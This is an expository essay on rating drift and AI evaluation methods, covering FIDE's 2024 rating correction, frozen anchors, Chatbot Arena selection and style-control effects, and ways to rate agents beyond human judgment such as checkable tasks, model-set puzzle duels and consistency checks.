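On March 1, 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of players between 1,000 and 2,000 and raised the minimum rating from 1,000 to 1,400 (*New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). The increase was 0.4 × (2,000 − rating), so a player rated 1,000 gained 400 points and one rated 1,500 gained 200. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that this affected about 350,000 players. FIDE also began calculating first ratings as if each newcomer had drawn two extra games against opponents rated 1,800, which raises very low first ratings and lowers very high ones.

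Anyone comparing ratings from before and after that day has to undo the change. It raised a player rated 1,500 to 1,700 without any improvement in their play. It also shrank the gap between players rated 1,500 and 1,900 from 400 points to 240, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 91% to 80%.

Sonas simulated the new rules on games from 2022 and 2023 and found that they would have removed about two thirds of the problem. Much of the rest remained because players above 2,000 kept their old ratings. However, vladchess (2024), in *FIDE rating changes*, found that after seven months, average ratings had fallen by 3 points among players aged 20 to 38 and by 7 among older ones. Newcomers averaged 1,571, compared with a corrected average of 1,599 for the 2023 newcomers, so the new group apparently started slightly closer to the floor. Seven months is a short time, and the newcomers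 of 2024 may have been weaker than those of 2023.

The same analysis compared FIDE's ratings with an independent rating system and found that players from several countries, including India, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan, were underrated. Many of them rarely play abroad, so their ratings drift separately from everyone else's. One worldwide correction can't fix this, because each country's ratings have drifted by a different amount.

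The rules can also move ratings. FIDE used to count any gap of more than 400 points as 400 for all players, so a top grandmaster who was certain to beat much weaker players gained 0.8 points per win. Fifty such wins would add 40 points but provide almost no evidence of skill. FIDE later stopped applying this rule to players rated 2,650 or more, a change that *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) dates to 18 months after the big correction.

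### Three kinds of anchor

An anchor is an agent or standard of play whose rating stays fixed so that the scale keeps its meaning. Human players make poor anchors because they improve, age and retire. A saved copy of a program is a better anchor because its strength stays the same, as long as the evaluator doesn't change its search budget, prompts or other settings.

A frozen agent becomes less useful as the others leave it behind. This is what to expect from 1,000 games against it on the logistic curve:

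| Lead over the anchor | Anchor's expected wins | Chance that it wins none | 95% range for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | Almost zero | ±22 points |
| 400 | 91 | Almost zero | ±37 |
| 800 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | ±109 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 37% | No reliable range |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 90% | No reliable range |

Once the anchor loses every game, an agent 1,600 points ahead of it has the same perfect record as one 2,400 points ahead. An evaluator should therefore add a second anchor while the first still wins about one game in ten, and rate both for a while under the same conditions. Each change of anchor adds some error. If each change is based on 1,000 games at a gap of 400 points, chance alone produces a total uncertainty of about ±84 points after five changes.

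Developers may also train their agent to exploit the particular flaws of a well-known frozen anchor, as KataGo's attackers did. This raises the agent's rating without making it better in general. Many language models also run only on their developers' computers, so evaluators lose the anchor when the company shuts it down. Models that evaluators can download and store are safer choices.

Perfect play can't drift or disappear, and Jones used it as the zero point for his Hex ratings. But it is available only for games small enough for a computer to solve, so coding agents have no equivalent reference. Agents close to perfect play also all end up with nearly the same rating.

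A fixed set of tasks can measure almost any skill, and an agent's score on it doesn't depend on which other agents are in the pool. Much like a frozen opponent, it stops being useful once agents are strong enough, because it can't distinguish between agents that solve every task. The tasks can also leak into training data, or developers can train on very similar ones.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter. They trained three versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, with another language model as the judge. The version trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a standard opponent, and the version trained on 70% Arena data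 won 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points. But the version trained on 70% Arena data scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9% against 66.5%). The evaluator should therefore keep some tasks private and use them rarely.

### Publishing only the best version

Ratings also rise if developers test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test models privately before release. They asked anonymous models who had made them and identified 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4. Models don't always identify themselves correctly, so the count is approximate.

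A measured rating is partly skill and partly luck, and the highest of several ratings has usually had good luck. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. The standard deviation combines two sources of variation:

total spread = √(true spread² + standard error²)

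The true spread is how much the variants really differ, and the standard error is how far luck in the votes typically moves a rating.

Singh and colleagues simulated this process. Their summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily.

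Nearly all of the disagreement comes from that spread. In the table, the spreads marked "implied" are the ones needed to produce the published gains:

| Source of the figure | Variants | Total spread | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 50 | 4.9 (implied) | 11 |
| Singh and colleagues, identical variants | 50 | 6.3 | 14 |
| Singh and colleagues, true spread of 20 | 50 | 21 | 47 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 27 (implied) | 50 |
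| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 65 (implied) | 100 |

The second and third rows come from the paper's appendix, which gives the gains as 17.7 and about 56 points. The table uses the exact factor, whereas the appendix uses an approximation that is somewhat too high for 50 variants.

LMArena's reply does not give a standard error, but 11 points is almost exactly what the best of 50 identical models would gain if the standard error were 5. By the formula in the appendix, 3,000 votes give a standard error of 6.3, so the two sides roughly agree about how much luck can add to the best score. They disagree about whether the variants are equally good. A gain of 100 points from only 10 variants would require some of them to be far better than others. It also doesn't fit the paper's figure of 50 points from 20 variants, so it is a poor estimate of what companies gained.

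The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that a difference like this is within the normal margin of error, but a company that can choose which rating to publish will still choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the versions probably did differ in strength, though by an uncertain amount.

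In the example with a true spread of 20, about 43 of the 47 points gained are real, meaning that the company has found a variant that voters prefer, and only about 4 are luck. LMArena is therefore right that any large gain must come mostly from a better model, at least by its voters' standards. The comparison with other companies can still be unfair, because a company that tests 50 variants can overtake one that has better models on average but submits only one. The gain is also misleading if customers get a different version from the one on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two were the same.

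Fresh votes reduce or remove the part of the gain due to luck. Suppose 3,000 votes produced a false gain of 14 points and the chosen model then collects another 2,000. The false gain falls to about 9 points if the site counts all the votes, and disappears on average if it counts only the new ones. In its reply, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, it planned to mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. It also planned to state publicly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark which models it had retired. These plans would make selection easier to see, but developers could still choose which version to release.

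Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site.

### Removing old models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by the spring of 2025. The site's code listed only 47 as retired. The other models were still on the leaderboard, but their ratings were based almost entirely on old votes.

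This does harm mainly because the kinds of questions people asked changed over time. Russian questions, for example, went from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but left the site early, its rating would hardly reflect that skill.

Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. If both types are equally common, B wins 55% of their games and leads by 35 rating points. If D is removed before the second type becomes common, B's win rate against D stays close to 90%, which implies a lead of 382 points. Removing D halfway through the simulation changed the ranking of all four models. The researchers made up the win rates, and few real models differ this sharply, so we can't infer from the simulation how large the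 errors on the Arena were.

Old models also connect the ratings of different periods. If no model from 2023 plays a model from 2025, comparing their ratings depends on chains of games through models from the years between. Each removal of a model leaves fewer such chains, and the remaining ones may pass through models with few votes or through games on different tasks.

### Comparing ratings from two dates

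The evaluator should keep several frozen agents of different strengths in the pool and rate them on both dates. Suppose three of them are rated 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 in January, and 960, 1,160 and 1,360 in December. The whole scale has dropped by 40 points, so the evaluator can add 40 to the December ratings. If each of these six ratings is uncertain by ±20 points and the errors are independent, the correction is uncertain by about ±16.

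If the December ratings are 900, 1,150 and 1,400 instead, the scale has stretched, and a gap of 250 points in December is equivalent to a gap of 200 in January. A new agent rated 1,300 in December would have been rated about 1,320 in January. This conversion is fairly reliable between the weakest and strongest anchors, but it is a guess above the strongest anchor, where a superhuman agent is likely to be. If one anchor has gained 60 points and another has lost 30, no simple correction will work. The tasks or the testing conditions have probably changed, and the evaluator should find out how before comparing ratings from the two months.

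Sonas's test is also worth running on games from both dates, since it requires no anchors. The evaluator groups the games by rating gap and checks how often the favorites won. If 200-point favorites scored 76% in January and 68% in December, a 200-point gap corresponded to a smaller advantage in December.

The evaluator should also list which agents joined or left, and fit the ratings again using only the agents present on both dates. If this changes the gaps between their ratings a lot, the new ratings depend on which agents are in the pool. When an operator changes the rating method, for example by raising a rating floor or adding features such as answer length to the model, the evaluator should fit the games from both dates with the same method.

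Developers should say how many versions they tested and how they chose the one they submitted. If they tested more than one, the evaluator should rate the chosen version on new games only. The number of versions isn't enough to correct the rating, because the false gain from selection also depends on how much the versions differed and how many games each played.

If both agents still exist in their original form, the evaluator can avoid most of these corrections by testing them against each other. For example, a monitor saved in January can check code written by an agent released in December, whereas the grandmasters of 1978 can't play those of 2008 at full strength. About 550 planted flaws would usually be enough to tell whether the monitor misses 8% of them or the 5% predicted from the ratings.

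## Separating skill from what pleases the judge

When an evaluator plants a flaw in a program, the test has a factual result, because the monitor either flags the flaw or misses it. Chess games also have factual results, because the rules define checkmate. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users decide which model wins by voting. The site fits ratings to these votes much as it would to chess results, but the ratings measure the ability to win votes. This matches skill only to the extent that voters recognize and prefer good answers.

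Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 70%, and their errors are independent. Then A alone is right on 27% of questions, and B alone is right on 7%. If voters always recognize the right answer, and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong, A gets 60% of the votes and leads by 70 rating points. If they recognize the right answer only one time in five, and otherwise choose at random, A gets 52% and leads by 14. Both ratings predict future votes accurately, but the second hides most of the difference in skill.

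Voters who can't judge the content don't really toss coins, however. They may pick the longer answer, or the one that looks more organized.

### Adding style to the rating model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × bold text + c₄ × lists

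The fit estimates the four coefficients together with the models' strengths. Each style feature compares the two answers by

(A's amount − B's amount)/(A's amount + B's amount)

The length feature is 0.02 when a 520-token answer is compared with a 500-token one, but 0.33 when a 40-token answer is compared with a 20-token one. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients can be compared. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

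In a battle between an answer of 600 tokens and one of 200, the length feature is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation of this feature across all battles is 0.25 (an assumed figure), the rescaled value is 2. The long answer then gains 2 × 0.249, or about 0.5, in log-odds, which is 86 rating points. If the models are equally strong and the answers have the same formatting, the long answer should win 62% of the time. Even if the model that wrote the short answer is 50 points stronger, the long answer should win 55% of the time. An ordinary fit to many battles like this would rank the weaker model first, whereas style control attributes the 86 points to length.

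The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length only if models vary the length of their answers. If every model always wrote answers of one fixed length, it would be very hard to tell whether voters liked the content of a model's answers or their length.

Style control changed the 2024 leaderboard considerably. Several models could share a rank, so three of these four started in sixth place:

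| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose. On a harder subset of prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from 4th to 11th.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor because its coefficient was eight times the next largest. But controlling for formatting alone moved three of these four models further than controlling for length alone. Longer answers probably also contain more lists and headers, so the formatting terms pick up some of length's effect when the fit leaves length out. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was included. The combined correction is therefore easier to trust than any estimate of each feature's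 contribution.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji and tone to the ranking model. A language model sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero, so emoji probably did little by themselves to win votes.

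A simple preference for cheerfulness doesn't explain why very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena's examples of these tones suggest a possible reason. In the very negative example, the user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and the answer bluntly says this never happened. The negative example scolds the user for unnecessary wording, then gets a simple puzzle wrong, concluding that a girl with one sister has seven. A voter could easily prefer the first answer because it is right, but the fit would attribute some of that preference to tone. These are only two examples, so they don't show how common this is.

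### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put the model in second place, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it dropped to fifth with style control. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

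LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 battles involving that version, whose answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Meta had tested many private variants before the release, so it had many chances to learn what voters liked.

Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, but the released version was 30 places lower. Either the experimental version gave better answers in ways unrelated to style, or it pleased voters in ways that the four style features missed. The ranks don't show how much each contributed, especially since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. Anyone who relied on the experimental version's second place, or even its style-controlled fifth place, would have badly overestimated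 how well the released version would do with the same voters.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026) describes the Arena's current policy of listing only models that are generally available to the public. This prevents a company from advertising one model's rating while releasing another, but the company can still train the released model to please voters.

### A tie between an old model and a new one

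Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it then ranked second of 155 models on an index that combines many benchmarks, but it has since fallen to 37th of 240. It scored 27% on a very hard set of mathematics problems on which the best model now scores 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 first appeared on the Arena's general chat leaderboard in the week of November 16–22, 2026. These are the scores that Arena (2026) and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gave at the end of that week, with the web-development scores from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings:

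| Leaderboard | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1,502 | 1,502 | 1,503 |
| Web development | 1,824 (1st) | Outside the top 10 | Outside the top 10 |
| Coding by agents | 1,487 (1st) | 1,263 (10th) | Outside the top 15 |

In the Chinese report, Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 both score 1,503 in general chat, with margins of error of ±9 points for Fable 5.2 (5,216 votes) and ±3 for Opus 4.6 (84,188 votes). The difference is therefore uncertain by about ±9.5 points. If the rating model is right, Fable 5.2 should win between about 48% and 51% of votes against Opus 4.6, so the tie is not just a result of too few votes.

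In web development, the tenth-place model had 1,743 points, so Fable 5.2 should win at least 61% of votes against Opus 4.6. Fable 5.2 led second-placed Claude Opus 5.5 by only 5 points, well within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead on the Arena's main agent leaderboard, which measures what happens while agents work on users' tasks, scoring 27.4% to Opus 5.5's 19.1%.

The agent rankings also reflect more than skill, because one of the four signals in the coding index is how often users praise or complain about the agent. Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion alone Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead, by 1,346 to 1,338. Even so, Fable 5.2 scored 224 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the coding index and no higher in general chat.

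### Three explanations for the tie

Voters may be unable to tell which answer is better, because a wrong citation looks just like a right one until someone checks it. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes a ranking based on doctors, lawyers and engineers who check every citation and run every line of code. Claude Fable 5 scores 1,099 in that ranking and Opus 4.6 scores 1,042, so Fable 5 should win about 58% of comparisons. The two models were one point apart on the Arena.

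This suggests that careful readers see something ordinary voters miss. But the experts judged different prompts, so the gap may not be due only to who was judging. Surge AI, a data company, also has an interest in showing that expert graders are worth paying for. Its ranking didn't include Fable 5.2, and it put Fable 5.1 at 1,065, with a margin of error that overlaps with Opus 4.6's. So the experts might not have seen much difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 either.

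Another possibility is that the prompts are too easy. If someone asks for a birthday message, both models can write a good one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard based on users' votes, where coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which is extra computation before answering. It helped on difficult prompts but had little effect on the others, and difficult prompts were too rare to change the overall result.

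Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that a category for expert-level prompts, which are 5.5% of the total, separates models more sharply. Suppose Fable 5.2 wins 70% of votes on these prompts, a lead of 147 rating points, and 50% on all the others. Its overall share would be 51.1%, a lead of about 8 points, which is within the margin of error. The tie in general chat is therefore compatible with a large lead on expert-level prompts.

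Or voters may prefer something other than ability, such as warmth or agreement with their own opinions. The November scores probably include style control, since the Arena announced in 2025 that its search leaderboard would be an exception. If so, length and formatting don't explain much of the tie, but other preferences could.

Easy prompts probably explain much of it. Voters did separate the models on the web-development leaderboard, but building a website is harder than most chat requests, and users can also test whether the site works. The voters may have found the better model because the tasks were harder or because mistakes were easier to see.

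An evaluator could separate the explanations by having experts check a random sample of the answers that voters have compared. The same voters would then see the findings and vote again.

| Explanation | Experts' preference | Voters' second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can't see the difference | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |
| The prompts are too easy | About equal | About equal |
| Voters want something other than ability | Fable 5.2 | About equal |

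If experts prefer Fable 5.2 in 60% of pairs, about 200 pairs would be enough to detect that preference. The second vote is harder to interpret, because some people will change their votes just to agree with the experts. The evaluator should also compare the original votes on easy and hard prompts. If Fable 5.2 wins clearly on the hard ones, easy prompts explain at least part of the tie. All three explanations could be partly true, in which case the results would fall between the rows of the table.

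### Why style control is incomplete

Style control relies on votes on answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. Longer answers may win because voters like length, or because they contain more useful information. LMSYS gives the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when it writes out its reasoning and 70% when it doesn't. Voters who care only about correctness and spot every error will choose the longer answer 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. The style-control fit will give length a bonus of about 70 points. If one model writes out its reasoning more often than another, style control will take away credit the first model earned by being right.

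The choice of features can matter as much as the decision to control for style. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (The remaining votes include ties.) People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful thought. These are the ranks with different controls:

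| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Controlling for loading time is especially questionable for models with extended thinking, because the extra computation that slows them down also improves their answers on difficult prompts. The control can therefore remove some of the benefit of thinking along with any irrational preference for slow answers. An analysis of how good an answer a model can give should probably not control for loading time, though the case for doing so is stronger if the goal is to estimate which model people would choose at equal speed.

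The correction also assumes that each feature has the same effect in every battle, but the effect differs between kinds of tasks. In August 2025, the Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it went back to uncorrected ratings for search while it studied the difference.

Finally, style control removes only the features that someone has thought of and measured. In March 2026 the Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles, and it found two new biases in the votes: people favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. The Arena added a term for each bias. Developers can look for such preferences too, and a company that trains its models on votes may exploit one without knowing it exists.

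### Model judges

Many benchmarks replace human voters with a language model, which is cheaper but can favor long answers for the same reason. One of them, AlpacaEval, has a version that corrects for length, and LMSYS cites it as an earlier use of the same statistical technique. Its length feature is

tanh((A's length − B's length)/standard deviation of the difference)

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length eventually makes almost no difference. If the standard deviation is 300 tokens, leads of 1,500 and 3,000 tokens both count as almost 1. Unlike the Arena's feature, this one gives 520 tokens against 500 the same value as 40 against 20. A rating can therefore change with how the evaluator measures length, even if the judge and its decisions stay the same.

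Training on human votes can also raise a model's score with a model judge. As the previous section described, training on Arena data more than doubled one model's win rate with a model judge, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The questions used to measure the win rate also came from the Arena, so the model may have become better at answering them. But if the judge and the voters share a bias, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. To find out whether a model judge recognizes good work, the evaluator should compare its choices with answers that someone has checked.

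### Changing the style at random

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but LMArena's work on tone the following year was still observational. In a randomized trial, the evaluator would write a longer version of each answer without adding information, then randomly choose which version each voter sees.

Suppose 1,000 voters compare A's original answers with B's and choose A 50% of the time. Another 1,000 compare longer versions of A's answers with B's and choose A 56% of the time. Since the facts are the same, the padding raises A's rating by about 42 points, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 70. Other kinds of padding might have different effects, so the evaluator should try several and check that the rewriting didn't add or remove anything important.

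The opposite experiment measures whether judges notice substance. The evaluator puts a serious error into half of the answers, chosen at random, and keeps their length, tone and formatting the same. If the errors reduce an answer's win rate from 50% to 48%, they lower its rating by only 14 points, and ratings based on these votes will be a poor measure of how often a model makes such errors. If the win rate falls to 20%, most judges are noticing them. Both experiments also work with model judges, and are cheaper to run that way because the same judge can evaluate both versions of every answer.

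An evaluator who has only votes should use them to forecast how people will vote. More votes can test the claim that users will prefer A's answers to B's 60% of the time, but they can't test whether A makes fewer dangerous mistakes. If two monitors write reports on the same code, for example, votes can show which report programmers find more convincing. To find out which monitor catches more flaws, the evaluator has to plant flaws in the code and count how many each monitor finds, or use one of the other methods that don't need a judge. It also helps to publish the ratings with and without style control, along with separate results for hard prompts.

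## Rating agents whose work the evaluator cannot judge

Chess engines can have ratings far above any human's because the rules decide who has won, so nobody needs to understand the moves to rate the engines. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that most fields have no contest with rules that decide the winner. An AI system could therefore become much better than the best people in such a field without anyone noticing.

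Manheim imagines an evaluator in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters understood chess much better than the programs. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and a decade later the engines were all better than the graders. The grades would have become meaningless, but nobody depended on them, because the engines could play each other.

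Evaluators of medical AI are often in the position of that imaginary evaluator, since they compare a system's diagnoses with labels from human experts. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scans show a tumor that doctors can see, and another 20 show one that no doctor can see. A system that finds all 120 tumors loses marks for 20 false alarms, while a system that only copies the doctors gets a perfect score. The evaluator could discover the mistake by checking which patients developed cancer over the following year, but Manheim doubts anyone would bother.

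Medical treatment is harder to evaluate. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it and never learn whether it would have worked. A randomized trial could settle the question, but the doctors would first have to agree to run it. Even a good measure of outcomes can miss part of an agent's ability. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they keep to the speed limit, so we can't tell from their record whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

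Manheim's argument applies to any test in which people supply the right answers. Several methods try to work without them, and each has a different weakness.

### Tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check

Some tasks are too hard for any human expert, but a program can easily check a proposed answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends building tests from such tasks. One of Epoch AI's tests uses mathematics problems that people had tried and failed to solve. In other tests, the agent tries to reach the best result it can, such as the fastest version of a numerical program. Many of these tasks have a human record, but the scale also covers results better than that record.

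The open problems are hard to devise, and every agent that fails scores zero, however close it came. For work that no program can check, Epoch AI suggests relying on people who already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. This stops working once the judges can't follow what they are grading, so it only postpones Manheim's problem.

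### Contests in which models set the problems

In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a mathematical contest. Each gave a notary thirty problems for the other to solve within fifty days. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of his. Tartaglia had found a way to solve cubic equations when no method was publicly known. Spectators could see who had won without knowing the method, because checking a solution to an equation is much easier than finding one.

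In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) set up similar duels between language models. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must also supply such an input. If the proposer's input doesn't work, the solver gets a point. If it works and the solver fails, the proposer gets the point. If both succeed, nobody scores. A computer checks the answers by running the function.

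Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, which cost about $2,400. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with an Elo rating of 1,746, and GPT-5.5 came second with 1,445. That gap gives GPT-5.4 an expected score of 85% against GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 had done better on four of the five established tests that Henniger and Poesia used for comparison. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the ratings and these tests ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

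Most of the gap between the top two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, comes from setting puzzles. They solved 98.9% and 97.6% of their opponents' valid puzzles, but won 60.4% and 38.2% of their rounds as proposers. Setting a good puzzle was hard for every model. Opponents solved 55.6% of all the puzzles, and in another 28.2% of cases the proposer's own solution was wrong.

A proposer can also win with a puzzle that it couldn't have solved itself. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The solver fails because it lacks information that the proposer had from the start, so its failure is weak evidence of who reasons better. The strongest proposers in the duels favored puzzles of roughly this kind, and about half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. When three models tried all the puzzles from the duels, they solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and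 94% of the puzzles about manipulating digits.

To test for this problem, Henniger and Poesia asked the proposers to solve their own puzzles again without their notes. For 95% of the valid puzzles, either the opponent or the proposer found a solution, but most of these were easy puzzles that the opponent had solved. The proposers failed to solve again about 22% of the puzzles that had won them a point. Henniger and Poesia take the unsolved puzzles as a sign of real difficulty, but hidden information would produce the same result. An evaluator could count only the puzzles that their proposers can solve again from scratch.

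Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve everyone else's. Their rating model treats each attempt as a game between a solver and a problem:

log-odds of a correct answer = solver's ability − problem's difficulty

This is the Bradley–Terry model with problems as some of the players. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote harder problems and came first overall, by 1,919 points to 1,870. GPT-5.4 was much better than Gemini at setting problems in the puzzle duels, so the ability to set hard problems seems to depend on the kind of problem.

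Every other model solved 39% of the problems, which therefore provided no information about who was better. But the contest gets harder as stronger models join. Problems by the two newest models defeated at least one of the three best older solvers 27.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for problems by the other models. (This comparison includes 275 problems by the newcomers, though they wrote only 60 for the main ranking, so it apparently draws on extra runs.)

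The weak point is the verifier, GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant. When at least one solver gets a problem wrong, GPT-5.4 decides whether the problem is valid and which answer is right. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched GPT-5.4's decision on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. Among the problems both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time. Both verifiers might still reject a correct answer that neither can verify. A much stronger contestant would then lose points for correct answers, like the system that found the invisible tumors.

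### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator who doesn't know the answers to several questions may still know how those answers should be related. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of reaching the final, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested AI systems for contradictions like this.

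Their first subject was Leela, a superhuman chess engine. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and a difference of 0.5 is worth 25 percentage points of expected score. The researchers compared pairs of positions that should have the same score. For example, rotating a board makes no difference if it has no pawns and castling is impossible, and neither does playing a move when it is the only legal one. The last two columns give the share of pairs whose scores differed by more than the stated amount:

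| Change to the position | Pairs tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner who can't judge either estimate can still see that they contradict each other.

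With eight times as much search, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse. With 1,600 steps of search per position, Leela's scores differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of these positions, compared with 0.05% of random ones. As with the attacks on KataGo, random testing underestimates how many failures a deliberate search can find.

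Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models of the time to forecast events in later years. The percentages below are the share of question sets with what they called a strong violation:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals can't fall over time, and record times can't rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
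| P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the first two rules, a strong violation means an error of more than 20 percentage points. For the last rule, it means a difference of more than 0.04 between the two products, because the researchers took the square root of the difference before applying the same threshold. The high figures in the last row may therefore be due as much to this stricter limit as to the difficulty of the rule.

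Consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the first, second and fourth rules, and a chess engine that rates every position as a draw passes all four chess checks, but neither has any skill. Training a model to pass particular checks also may not make it more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An evaluator should therefore keep some checks secret from the developer.

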